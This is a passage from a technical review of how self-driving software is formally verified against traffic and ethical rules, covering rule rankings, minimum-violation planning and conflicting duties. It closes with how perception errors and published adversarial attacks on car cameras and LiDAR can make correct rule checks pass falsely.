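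The changed policy satisfies the requirement, but by the logic's definition the drone still has no obligation to avoid the playground. Obligations come from the policy with the highest reward, and that policy is the same as before, so the requirement is a norm the designers have imposed from outside.

Makarova and Abbas, who also keep the norm apart from the reward, try to close this gap by assuming a second, implicit reward that nobody has to write down and whose best policies satisfy the norm. However, they acknowledge that ordinary step-by-step rewards cannot express some requirements in linear temporal logic, as other researchers have shown, and they suspect that the same holds for their own probabilistic formulas. If they are right, one would need a logical formula to decide which histories deserve high values, and deriving the obligation from those values would be circular. This would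 be a serious problem because the attraction of DAU was that duties follow from values.

The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it discards the actions that make satisfying the norm too unlikely and switches to the best remaining action if this raises the reward. It stops when no single switch helps, so it can miss a better policy that requires two changes at once. Occasional random switches make this less likely. On a six-state model of a robot avoiding a hazard, the algorithm with its best setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

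Makarova and Abbas claim that every intermediate policy satisfies the norm, but the algorithm as printed doesn't ensure this. It tests the probability of success from the state where the switch occurs, while the norm concerns the probability from the starting state. Suppose the norm requires a 50% probability of success, and the agent reaches a certain junction 60% of the time and fails otherwise. An action that succeeds 90% of the time at the junction gives an overall probability of 54%. Switching to an action that succeeds 50% of the time passes the test but lowers the overall probability to 30%. Repeating the test from the starting state after each switch would fix this.

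#### Duties after a mishap

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used the drone to check a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once an agent has violated another obligation. When there is a high reward at a checkpoint, the drone ought to be there at the next step with a probability of at least 70%. The checker confirmed that if the drone slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to go back to the start with a probability of at least 60% and try again.

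They treat the slip as a violation, but the first duty concerned only the probability of reaching the checkpoint, and a drone that chose the right direction had met that duty before the wind pushed it off course. A drone that flew north on purpose would be a better example of a violation, and it would have the same duty to return.

### Verifying programs that drive

Other researchers check the decision-making program itself, without assigning values to its futures. The program is a rational agent with beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and plans for reaching them. A plan specifies which event triggers it, which beliefs must hold, and which actions follow. Researchers often write such agents in the Gwendolen language and check them with AJPF, a model checker that examines every possible execution of the program in a given environment. A successful check shows that the program *meets* a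 requirement in that environment, which the DAU checker is not designed to show.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) gives an early driving example, a cruise-control agent that may accelerate if it believes that it is safe to do so and that the human driver is neither accelerating nor braking. The researchers proved that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Another version follows the UK rule of keeping to the leftmost lane except to overtake.

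#### A taxi on a grid

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, built a taxi that picks up and drops off passengers on a grid of squares. The grid has fixed obstacles, which the taxi detects only when it reaches a neighbouring square. It remembers them, finds ways around them, and refuses a ride if there is an obstacle at the pick-up or drop-off point.

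Fernandes and colleagues published a proof about how the taxi behaves when a collision is unavoidable. Obstacles occupy three of the four squares around the taxi, and the simulation treats the fourth as temporarily blocked. Each obstacle would cause low, moderate or high damage. The proof shows that the taxi always chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate-damage one if there is one. It covers one arrangement of three obstacles, with all the damage levels they might have, and AJPF explored 25,465 states to complete it.

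The damage in question is damage to the taxi. A pedestrian would probably dent it less than a wall, so the proof does not show that the taxi makes an acceptable choice. (The next section covers agents that rank ethical principles.)

#### Rules at junctions

In *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher moved from obstacles to traffic law by translating UK Highway Code rule 170 into temporal logic and then into plans for an agent. The rule requires drivers to watch out for other road users and not to cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. The translation represents "there is a safe gap" as a belief that the agent either has or lacks, and specifies no distance or speed.

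Alves, Dennis and Fisher extended earlier work to rules 170, 171 and 172 of the Highway Code, which also cover stop signs and give-way signs. In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), they verified 30 properties at two levels. They checked eighteen on a design made of timed automata, using UPPAAL, and the other twelve on the agent's Gwendolen program, using AJPF. The design can include time limits, such as how long the car should wait, although the researchers had to choose these limits because the Highway Code gives none. Checking the program lets them trace when the agent applied a rule and which beliefs led it to do so. The two checks are independent, so neither proves that the program implements the design.

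The properties concern a single car on a nine-by-nine grid, because model checking becomes too slow on much larger grids. The agent decides whether to enter a junction, but it has no speed, trajectory or procedure for avoiding collisions.

Some of the logical formulas also need repair. The formula for rule 170 requires that once the car has seen a safe gap, the gap must last until the car enters. If a pedestrian steps out before then and the car correctly waits, it still violates the formula. The formula for rule 172, read literally, requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment, presumably because it uses "and" where it should use "if". The automata and the agent program simplify the formulas further, so these mistakes needn't affect the 30 properties. But because of them, proving properties of the program does not yet prove that it obeys the Highway Code.

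The formulas also leave out where things are on the road. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* addresses this with a logic that can describe space as well as time. A formula in this logic can be false because another vehicle occupies the space ahead, which is closer to what a driver means by saying there is no safe gap. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) sets out a plan to translate rules from such a logic into timed automata and then into agents.

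#### Where the beliefs come from

All these driving agents receive their beliefs from another component. In the 2013 work, an abstraction engine supplies statements such as "there is a car ahead in the left lane". The taxi gets its beliefs from a simulated environment written in Java. Alves and colleagues exclude sensors and localisation from their first junction paper and generate the junction events at random in their second.

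Random events usefully test whether the agent responds correctly to every combination of beliefs, but they don't test whether those beliefs are true. Like the Autoware proof described earlier, the cruise-control property would still hold if perception missed a vehicle ahead. AJPF's property language can refer both to what an agent believes and to what is true in its environment, so one could check whether the two agree. In these studies, however, the environment is a program, so agreement with it would provide no evidence about a camera's accuracy.

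## Choosing between duties that conflict

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a stopped van that blocks its lane. A cyclist is approaching in the opposite lane, which is separated from the car's lane by a solid line. The car can wait ten minutes for the van to leave. It can cross the line now and pass 0.8 metres from the cyclist, less than the 1.5 metres it ought to leave. Or it can wait eight seconds for the cyclist to pass and then cross.

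| Option | Missing clearance (m) | Time across the line (s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Pass now | 0.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Pass after the cyclist | 0 | 5 | 8 |

When duties conflict, every option breaks at least one rule. Some traffic codes make an exception for stopped vehicles, but legislators can't foresee every conflict, and staying still can also cause harm. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) cites reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. The car therefore needs a way to decide which rule to break.

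### Costs and constraints

Control software often chooses a path by minimising a cost subject to constraints. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), by the engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, links costs to consequentialism, the ethical tradition that judges actions by their outcomes, and constraints to deontology, which judges them by duties. No benefit can outweigh a constraint, so choosing whether to treat the solid line as a cost or a constraint is partly an ethical decision.

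If the line is a constraint, the car waits for ten minutes. If breaking any of the three rules only adds a penalty, the answer depends on the weights. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for each missing metre of clearance, 1 for each second across the line and 0.1 for each second of delay. Waiting then adds 60 points, passing now adds 12, and passing after the cyclist adds 5.8, so the car lets the cyclist go by and then crosses. But if a long group of cyclists takes two minutes to go by, passing after them adds 17 points, and the car squeezes past one of them instead. With a higher weight on clearance, the car would still do this, but only to avoid a longer delay. Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU) permits similar trades because it also puts everything on a single scale.

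If a designer made the clearance a constraint and left the other two rules as costs, the car would never squeeze past a cyclist to save time. But sometimes no path satisfies the constraints, for example because the car has come round a bend too fast to stop. The software then gives the car no path to follow in an emergency.

### Rulebooks

Ranking the rules avoids both problems. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes the method that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A rule against harming people, for example, could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that slowing down improves the score even when the car can't avoid a collision. No outcome is ruled out completely,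 because the car must choose something even when every option is terrible.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose the cyclist's clearance ranks above both the line and the delay, and the rulebook does not rank those two against each other. Passing after the cyclist is then better than passing now, because it is worse only on delay and better on clearance, which ranks higher. Waiting is also better than passing now. But waiting and passing after the cyclist are incomparable, because waiting is better on the line, passing after the cyclist is better on delay, and they tie on clearance.

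The rulebook therefore forbids the dangerous pass and leaves the choice among the other options open. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because whoever writes the rulebook doesn't have to settle details they don't care about. The planner still has to choose an action, so the developers add priorities until the ranking is complete. If the rule about the line ranks above the rule about delay, the car waits. If the order is reversed, the car passes after the cyclist has gone by.

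Censi and colleagues prove that such additions can't reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. The same holds for merging two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum and for adding a new rule below all the others. A new rule at the top could overturn any preference set by the rules below it. A regulator could therefore publish a short list of priorities and let manufacturers add their own rules below it.

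The researchers tested two complete rankings on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, for passing a stationary vehicle that left some room in the lane. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more space when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in the lane and passed closer when lane keeping came first.

In another test, the researchers gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car could not avoid a collision under the test's braking limit. With a single rule against collisions, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit more slowly. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause. With this ranking, the planner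 kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed.

Under that ranking, the planner would hit a cyclist on the wrong side of the road to avoid an empty parked car. To prevent this, a rule about harm to people would have to rank above both collision rules, and nuTonomy's illustrative hierarchy does put human safety at the top. Censi and colleagues also claim that the fault example fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). This seems too strong, because the rulebook still needs something like the RSS formulas to determine who is at fault.

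The company's production software had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Planning for the smallest violation

Minimum-violation planning searches for the path whose rule violations are the least important and as small as possible. If the rules are completely ranked, it compares two paths by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ and ignores all lower rules, just as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter that differs.

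This comparison is too sensitive if the scores are exact. If clearance to the van ranks above delay, the car would wait ten minutes rather than pass after the cyclist and come one centimetre too close to the van. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (April 2026), Halder, Kiltz and colleagues therefore sort violations into levels. They take each rule's satisfaction margin in signal temporal logic (STL), count only the negative part, and assign it to an interval such as "slight" or "serious".

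The planner then combines the levels into one number. Suppose clearance and the line each have levels from 0 to 3, and delay has levels from 0 to 7. In binary, clearance and the line need two digits each, and delay needs three. If the order of priority is clearance, delay, line, the planner writes the digits in that order, which is the same as multiplying clearance by 32, delay by 4 and the line by 1, then adding the results. If the line ranks above delay, the multipliers are 32 for clearance, 8 for the line and 1 for delay.

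| Option | Clearance level | Delay level | Line level | Total if delay ranks above line | Total if line ranks above delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Pass now | 2 | 0 | 2 | 66 | 80 |
| Pass after the cyclist | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 17 |

The car chooses the option with the lowest total, so it passes after the cyclist under one ranking and waits under the other. Delay and the line together can add at most 31 to the total, which is less than a single level of clearance adds. With these multipliers, unlike the weights above, a long delay therefore never justifies a worse violation of the clearance rule.

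Levels can also hide differences in severity. If 5 and 30 centimetres of missing clearance fall into the same level, the planner treats them as equal and may choose the closer pass to save time. Halder and colleagues found in 10,000 artificial problems that finer levels reduce such errors.

The revised satisfaction margin also accounts for how long a violation lasts. The original margin reflects only the worst moment, so once a car has moved a metre over the line to pass the van, returning to its lane doesn't improve its score. Under the revised margin, the car scores better if it returns sooner.

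The planner was tested with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a motion-planning benchmark. In one scenario, the simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The usual alternative, which optimises one rule after another, failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average in the others, compared with 0.38 seconds for the new planner.

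A solve time of 0.38 seconds is still slow for a planner meant to produce a new plan every 0.2 seconds. The plans also cover only three seconds. Passing the van takes five seconds in the example, so the car could begin to pass without checking that the opposite lane will stay clear until it finishes. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on a real vehicle. They suggest that a human operator or an automated checker should approve deliberate violations.

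Their article also shows how much the car's behavior depends on the ranking. In its running example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the car goes around it because progress ranks above lane keeping. In the twelve-rule list, lane keeping ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last. The rule about not slowing traffic wouldn't make the car go around either, because it doesn't apply when a slow vehicle is ahead. With that list, the car would wait behind the broken-down vehicle for as long as it stood there.

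#### Planning without a fixed ranking

Wu and Lyu (March 2026) object that a fixed ranking can't adapt to the situation. They divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. When the rules conflict, their planner first finds the smallest total violation of the negotiable rules that makes a solution possible. It then allows slightly larger violations and compares the resulting paths by the risk to each road user, calculated as the probability of a collision times its severity times the person's vulnerability. The planner discards any path if another is no riskier for anyone and less risky for someone. It picks the remaining path closest to what an ordinary controller would have done.

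The two simulated scenes are harder than the case of the van. In one, an ambulance approaches from behind while a pedestrian steps into the road, and the automated car steers gently to the left while slowing down. In the other, a runaway car approaches from behind while the automated car waits at a red light. The smallest violation would be to move only slightly into the emergency lane, but that would leave it exposed to the runaway car. After comparing the risks, the automated car accelerates further into that lane.

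The method could go wrong with the van, because it adds up violations of very different importance. Suppose it measures them all in metres, and waiting leaves the car 10 metres short of its goal. Passing now takes the car 2 metres over the line and 0.7 metres too close to the cyclist, a total of 2.7. In the published tests, the planner considers only plans whose totals are within 4 of the minimum, so it would never consider waiting. Passing after the cyclist doesn't help, because the plan covers only two seconds and the cyclist needs eight. A designer could prevent this by making the cyclist's clearance non-negotiable, but in the tests the only non-negotiable rule is to stay on the drivable area.

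The severity term in the risk formula depends on the masses of both parties in a collision and their relative speed. With the published values, a collision with a five-tonne ambulance scores almost six times as high as one with a pedestrian at the same speed and probability, even after the adjustment for vulnerability. This doesn't distort the planner's comparison of paths, because the planner doesn't add up the risks of different road users, but it would mislead anyone who used the scores to decide which person to put at risk.

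### Proving that an agent takes the least bad plan

The planners above search for good paths, but without a proof that they always find the best one. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) prove properties of how a rational agent chooses among a few plans. Their case studies concerned unmanned aircraft, not cars.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues), explains how the agent works. The agent is written in Ethan, an extension of the Gwendolen language that later driving agents also used. In normal operation it uses plans that programmers supplied and that are assumed to have been verified in advance. If no plan applies, or one has failed, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns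 it risks violating, and the agent compares the labels using a ranking for the current phase of flight.

The agent compares the gravest concern that each plan violates and prefers the plan whose concern is less grave. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the ranks below. In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. The concerns, from least to most grave, are damage to the aircraft itself, collision with airport equipment, collision with people on the ground, and collision with a manned aircraft.

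| Plan | Concerns at risk | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), person on the ground (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. An "ethical governor", an earlier idea from military robotics, would have been less useful here because it blocks every plan it classifies as unethical, and all three plans risk some harm. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) likewise contrasts this agent with systems that classify choices only as ethical or not.

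The researchers verified the agent by model checking, as with the driving agents in the previous section. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports their finding that whenever the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other available plans are worse.

The agent would handle the van badly, because it records only whether a plan violates a concern and not by how much. Suppose endangering the cyclist is the most serious concern, followed by delay and then the line. Waiting for ten minutes violates the concern about delay. Passing after the cyclist delays traffic by only eight seconds, but this violates the same concern, and passing also breaks the rule about the line. The agent therefore waits, even though delay ranks above the line. Rewriting the concern as "do not delay traffic by more than a minute" would solve the problem, since only waiting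 would then violate it.

The proof also depends on the planner that supplies the plans. If the planner never generates a plan to pass after the cyclist, or fails to label a plan that endangers the cyclist, the agent can make a terrible choice without contradicting the theorem. Dennis and colleagues therefore claim only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan to the best of its beliefs. Fisher likewise writes in workshop slides that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

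### Who decides the ranking?

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the ranking themselves. Censi and colleagues think engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set those priorities after an informed public debate, with manufacturers free to choose the rest.

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a philosophical paper from the 2019 AIES conference on AI and ethics, discusses an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Most wanted to save the larger group, but they also tended to favour the young over the old and the rich over the poor. The paper treats these preferences as largely irrelevant to what a car should do.

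The paper takes its alternative from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished duties of right, which the state may enforce, from duties of ethics, which it may not. A self-driving car should follow the duties of right, because nobody may impose their private ethics on other road users. Legal duties can still conflict by accident. For example, one law might require drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbid stopping outside military bases, and the two conflict if there is a stop sign outside a base. The deontic principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted implies that such a conflict can't exist, so the paper favors logics that can represent the conflict and then require someone to resolve it.

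Gerdes and Thornton's costs would let the car weigh the two duties against each other. On the Kantian account, the state may not enforce contradictory duties, so a legislature, court or other public authority has to revise one of them. The paper holds that revising either duty would be legitimate and that the choice may differ between jurisdictions.

Under this account, it seems the car should wait behind the van, since arriving on time is its mission and not a legal duty. If the law also required the car to clear the way for an ambulance behind it, two legal duties would conflict, and the legislature would have to add an exception. The UK Highway Code already has one in rule 129, which allows drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A car in the UK could therefore pass the van once the cyclist has gone by.

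In the paper's most troubling example, five people are illegally crossing a highway, and a car can't stop in time but can swerve and kill one motorcyclist instead. Where manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, the paper predicts that they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs less to compensate than five. Where the pedestrians' own fault rules out compensation, it predicts that the car will continue and kill the five. The paper considers both results legitimate. But legislators wrote these liability rules to decide who pays after an accident, and probably never considered whom a car should hit. A decision on that question would be more legitimate if it came from an authority that had addressed it directly.

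In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property, and they prohibit any distinction between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The commission also concluded that genuine choices between one life and another can't be standardised in advance. It said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but that those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to give priority to human life and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

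These rules fix the highest priorities but leave much of the order below them open. If the car came round a bend too fast to stop and had to hit either an empty van or the cyclist, the rules would require it to hit the van. They don't specify how long the car should wait before crossing the line.

### A correct proof about a wrong ranking

*Formal Raising* (2026) describes Dennis and colleagues' result as a proof that the agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". The theorem would also hold for a policy that ranked avoiding delay above a cyclist's safety.

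The paper on unmanned aircraft ranks violations inconsistently. In the text, a higher number means a graver violation, so a collision with a manned aircraft has rank 4. The printed program for the brake failure reverses the order and gives that collision rank 1. Since the agent turned left as intended, this is probably a misprint, or the program treated lower numbers as graver. An agent that combined the printed numbers with the definition in the text would drive straight at the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had obeyed its policy.

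Reviewers can catch such mistakes by checking a ranking against cases where they already agree on the answer. This won't settle cases on which reasonable people disagree, such as the choice between the motorcyclist and the five pedestrians. In those cases, a proof can still show that the car follows the ranking the responsible authority chose.

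## How false perception defeats a correct rule check

A car can break the law even if its rules are correctly translated and engineers have proved that its controller follows them. The software evaluates each rule on the perceived state, which may be false. If an object is missing from that state, the software never applies the rules about it. If a number is wrong, the rule may require too little. If a label is wrong, the software may apply a different rule.

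### A pedestrian who isn't on the list

The rule "If a pedestrian is crossing, stop" becomes G (crossing ⇒ stop). As with the earlier rule about a vehicle ahead, the check passes whenever perception misses the pedestrian, even if the car drives over the crossing at 50 km/h.

When perception misses a pedestrian, the rule can also pass with a large satisfaction margin. Signal temporal logic (STL) treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B" and takes the larger of the two margins. Suppose A is "a pedestrian is crossing", which is true when someone is less than 2 metres from the car's path. If the nearest person on the object list is 12 metres from the path, "not A" has a margin of +10. The whole rule then has a margin of at least +10, even if perception has missed a child standing in front of the car.

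A deadline for stopping makes the rule harder to defeat. Under G (crossing ⇒ F[0,2] stop), a single correct detection requires the vehicle to stop within two seconds, even if perception then loses the pedestrian. The rule is vacuously satisfied only if perception misses the pedestrian at every moment.

Perception can also report a pedestrian who doesn't exist. German law forbids hard braking without a compelling reason, but a pedestrian in the perceived state counts as one. A monitor would therefore accept an emergency stop that needlessly endangers the driver behind.

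### A front car that seems faster than it is

In the worked example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres. The formula for this gap subtracts the front car's stopping distance, which grows with the square of its speed. If the perception system measures the front car's speed as 25 metres per second, the formula subtracts too much and the calculated gap is too short.

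| | Correct reading | False reading |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the front car (m/s) | 20 | 25 |
| Its stopping distance (m) | 25 | 39.1 |
| Required gap (m) | 40.4 | 26.3 |
| Verdict on a real gap of 30 m | Too short | Safe |

The car passes the check with a gap that is 10 metres too short, although perception measured the gap itself correctly. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car has 55 metres to stop. A rear car that does only what RSS requires needs 65 metres, so it hits the front car at about 9 metres per second (33 km/h). The impact would be harder if the false reading also delayed its response. The false reading removes the guarantee but doesn't make a collision certain, because a rear car that braked as hard as the front one after the same half second would stop after 38 metres.

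Bounding only the distance error is therefore not enough to make this check trustworthy. Here, a speed error of 5 metres per second has the same effect as a distance error of 14 metres. At 30 metres per second, the same speed error would cut the required gap by 20 metres. An error in the other direction is mostly a nuisance. If perception underestimates the front car's speed as 15 metres per second, the required gap rises to 51 metres and the rear car drops back unnecessarily.

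### A wrong label

A rule check can also give the wrong result when perception gets every position and speed right. Under one of the right-of-way rules described earlier, a car must not proceed unless it has been granted the right of way. Suppose another driver slows for a pothole, and the software labels this as yielding. The rule check then treats the right of way as granted and no longer prohibits the car from pulling out.

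A wrong label can also trigger an exception to a rule. The UK ban on crossing a solid white line has an exception for passing stationary vehicles. A car that mistakes the end of a traffic queue for a parked vehicle might use this exception to cross the line and overtake the queue.

The limit in a speed rule comes from the label the car assigns to the sign. If a car reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 and drives at 75, its monitor computes a margin of +5 km/h when the true margin is −45.

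### What an attacker can make a car perceive

Rain, glare or a badly trained network can cause all these errors, and an attacker can also cause them deliberately. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys the attack methods that researchers have demonstrated.

Printed patterns have made detectors miss pedestrians and cars. One kind of pattern worked against visible-light and infrared detectors at once, so adding an infrared camera doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, reflected sunlight made a classifier classify a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Some attacks on signs use light effects that people can't see, or materials that only become active in a car's headlights at night. An inspector who looked at such a sign during the day might find nothing wrong with it.

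Other attacks add things to the perceived state. A car's perception system can detect images on electronic displays as pedestrians or speed limits, and objects placed near the road have caused LiDAR detectors to report vehicles that weren't there. Marks that looked like dirt on the road shifted the detected lane to the left, and a lane-centring system steered the car left as a result.

| Effect on the perceived state | Effect on the rule check |
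|---|---|
| A pedestrian or car is missing | Rules about that road user pass emptily |
| The car ahead seems further away | A gap that is too short passes |
| A speed limit is too high | Speeding passes |
| A vehicle appears that doesn't exist | Needless braking passes as justified |
| The lane is in the wrong place | Leaving the real lane passes as lane keeping |

Combining sensors is the usual protection against such errors, since a false object in the LiDAR data should conflict with the camera image. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack by Hallyburton and others that avoids this conflict by keeping the false data consistent with the camera image. The researchers tested it on five models that combine camera and LiDAR data in three ways, and on three LiDAR-only designs. Such an attack could cause the kind of joint failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected to be extremely rare.

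The survey shows what attackers can do to particular models under particular conditions, but not how large the errors are on average or whether the attacks work on cars people can buy.

### How large the errors are

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues measured errors in distance estimates and stop-sign detection. For distance, they used OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai whose neural network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. They altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed the car ahead, then compared the network's estimates with those for the original frames.

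Three of the four methods were real attacks. They use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the estimate, so an attacker needs access to the network. OpenPilot is open source. The fourth method added random noise without trying to find the most harmful change. The table gives the average error in metres for each range of distances.

| Change to the image | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
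|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| FGSM, a one-step attack | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| Auto-PGD, which improves its change over many steps | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| CAP-Attack, designed to run while the car is driving | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |

Positive errors are the dangerous ones because they mean that the car ahead seemed further away than it was. Chen and colleagues suggest that the errors are largest at short range because a nearby car fills more of the image, which gives the attack more pixels to use.

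In the RSS example, the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres. With the average Auto-PGD error, a real gap of 15 metres would look like 49 and one of 35 metres would look like 43, so both would pass the check. A gap of 25 metres would look like 33 and fail. If the rear car approached the front one slowly under this attack, its monitor would therefore raise the alarm at about 32 metres instead of 40. The attack could suppress the alarm completely only if the car were already within 20 metres. These figures use average errors, so the error in individual frames could be larger or smaller.

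Random noise had almost no effect on distance, so a car that passes tests with random noise may still be easy to attack. The results for stop signs were different. Chen and colleagues tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, which found 63% of stop signs with random noise, 61% with FGSM, 84% with RP2 (an attack designed for printed stickers) and 89% with Auto-PGD. Retrained versions of the detector found 97 to 98% in unaltered images, which gives an idea of normal performance. Random noise thus did more harm than the more elaborate RP2 and Auto-PGD attacks, so a detector that misses many signs isn't necessarily under attack.

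Attempts to correct the errors can create new ones. Chen and colleagues retrained the distance network on a mixture of attacked images, which cut the average Auto-PGD error within 20 metres from 34 metres to 6. However, with random noise, the retrained network underestimated distances between 60 and 80 metres by 43 metres on average. A car 70 metres ahead would seem to be 27 metres away, and the RSS check would require braking on a clear road.

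### Whether the attacks work on production cars

A car whose detector misses 39% of stop signs in single images will likely miss a smaller share of the signs on its route, because the camera records each sign many times as the car approaches and one correct detection may be enough. Tests on single images can therefore exaggerate the danger.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier and claimed that its altered speed-limit signs fooled the system consistently in real driving conditions. The result is hard to generalise because other manufacturers may use very different software.

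Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers could hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four car models, made in 2023 and 2024 by best-selling brands in the United States. Since manufacturers keep their networks secret, the researchers designed the stickers on two public networks and then tried them on the cars, as a real attacker would probably have to. They rebuilt three published attacks. On public networks, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the results.

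One of the four car models recognised both kinds of sign and the others recognised only one, which made five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with three attacks and two public networks, trying each of the 30 combinations three times. The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 combinations and never in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one network to another. An attack that had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car failed on all four models.

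Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car model. The original papers reported success rates below 50% for these two attacks when transferred, and below 20% for one of them, but here both worked in every run. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still work reliably against a particular model.

Each combination had only three runs, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The tests were also run at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. At higher speeds a car has less time to detect a sign, which might help the attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems too high, because they count every car from five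 brands after testing one model from each of four.

#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think that memory may partly explain the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds.

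In temporal logic, such a car follows a rule with the operator "once": if it has detected a stop sign at some point on this approach, it must stop. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a single success is enough to make the car believe in a false sign. An attack that works in half of all frames may never hide a sign, but it would produce a false one every time. When Wang and colleagues required published hiding attacks to meet the stricter standard, some success rates fell from between 50 and 90% to 6.6% or less.

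Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. All six attacks on the stop-sign display of the car without memory failed, while the car that the attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the manufacturers' networks probably matter too. The tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs, so the 6.67% figure doesn't cover false signs, which should be at least as easy to produce in a car with memory.

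### Perception errors and collisions

Neither study measured collisions. Chen and colleagues used recordings, in which a car can't respond to a false distance. Wang and colleagues checked which sign the car displayed to its driver, and a driver may notice a stop sign that the display doesn't show. In the lane attack described by Gupta and Passerone, the car did steer in the wrong direction, but steering out of a lane causes a collision only if something is in the way.

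To connect a perception error to a crash, testers need to compare the perceived and true states over the same run, as *MoDitector* does in a simulator. Without that comparison, an attack's success rate measures only how often perception fails, which could be far more often than the vehicle crashes.

Collisions can also happen when perception appears to work. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica. She was crossing mid-block, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. She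 reported minor injuries.

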